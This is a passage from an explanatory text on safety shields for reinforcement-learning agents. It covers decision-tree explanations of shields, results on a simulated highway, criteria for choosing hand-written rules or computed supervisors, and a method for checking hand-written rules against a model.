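In June 2026, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proposed explaining shields with decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the nearest car less than 20 metres away?", and ends in an answer. Their method has three levels:

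- One tree sorts all states into four groups: safe, critical (some actions are too risky), dangerous (every action is too risky) and unsafe (a violation has occurred).
- For a critical or dangerous state, a second tree shows which actions the shield permits.
- For a blocked action, a third tree shows how it could lead to a violation even if the agent acted as safely as possible afterwards.

The researchers tested the method on a slippery grid, a taxiing aircraft and a simulated highway. The table gives two of the highway results, both for an agent that could change its speed.

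| Highway | Entries in the shield's table | Nodes in one tree for everything | Nodes in the first-level tree | Average nodes in a second-level tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45 |

The first-level tree for three lanes has 28 questions and 29 possible endings, and it classifies every state correctly. To find out why the shield blocked a lane change, an investigator can follow one path through this tree and then one through a second-level tree.

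Checking the whole shield takes more reading because every critical or dangerous ending has its own second-level tree. If 12 of the 29 endings needed trees of average size, the two levels together would have about 600 nodes, more than the single tree. The hierarchy is therefore better for explaining one decision than for approving the complete supervisor.

The trees are also compact partly because people supplied useful questions, such as how far away the nearest car in a lane is. Rieder and colleagues judge readability by the number of nodes and leave a user study to future work. In the capture-the-flag experiment described earlier, showing specifications as decision trees did not significantly improve people's judgement, so a small tree may still be hard to check. A tree also reproduces any mistake in the shield's model, so if the model leaves out worn brakes, the tree will classify a dangerous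 speed as safe.

### Choosing a kind of supervisor

The table summarises how a project's circumstances affect the choice. It reflects the evidence above and in earlier sections, but no experiment has tested it as a whole.

| Question | Hand-written rules are likely to suit | A computed supervisor is likely to suit |
|---|---|---|
| How many hazards are there? | A few that can be handled separately | Many, or a few that interact over time |
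| How good is the model? | It is too poor to predict the danger, but simple limits are known | Engineers have checked it against the real machine |
| How large is the state space? | Too large to search, though one or two measurements reveal the danger | Small enough to search after removing irrelevant detail |
| Who must audit it? | Someone who has to approve each condition | Someone who can review the model and the test results |
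| How often does the job change? | Rarely, or one limit at a time | Often, in ways that affect many rules but are easy to add to the model |
| What does a needless intervention cost? | Little, such as a short wait | Enough to justify the work of modelling |

The quality of the model matters most, because a precise calculation from a wrong model can permit a dangerous action. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that building an approximate model is worth the effort when an agent has to learn safely. Their evidence comes from small simulated tasks, where the model was easy to write.

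The answers may favor different supervisors. For instance, a warehouse robot might face few hazards but lose a lot of time to needless stops. In such cases, engineers can write the rules by hand and use a model to check them.

### Writing rules by hand and checking them against a model

The mixed method keeps the readable rules on the machine and tests them with the exhaustive check described earlier. For every safe state and every action the policy could propose, a program compares the action the hand-written supervisor would carry out with the actions that a computed safe set permits. It lists two kinds of disagreement:

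- The supervisor would carry out an action that is not permitted, which is a missed hazard.
- The supervisor would override a permitted action, which may be a needless intervention.

If the program finds no missed hazards, a supervised machine that starts in the safe set and behaves as the model predicts can never leave it. The "brake at 5 cells or less" rule from the wall example would pass this test, but the program would list its needless stops.

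An engineer has to examine each disagreement, because the model may be wrong. A rule that brakes earlier than the model requires may be needlessly cautious, or its author may have allowed for a slow sensor that the model omits. The written record for the rule should explain which is the case.

*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a related design, except that a computer also writes the backup program. The method proves that this short program keeps a modelled system within a safe region. Like the rover's supervisor, the supervisor here checks the predicted next state to decide when to switch from the neural network to the backup. A hand-written backup would also work, as long as someone could prove that it keeps the system within the region.

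The check needs a model small enough to search, but the machine does not have to store the resulting table or consult it in real time. Engineers can repeat the check whenever they change a threshold or replace the brakes. It works best if different people write the rules and the model, since one person would probably omit the same hazard from both.
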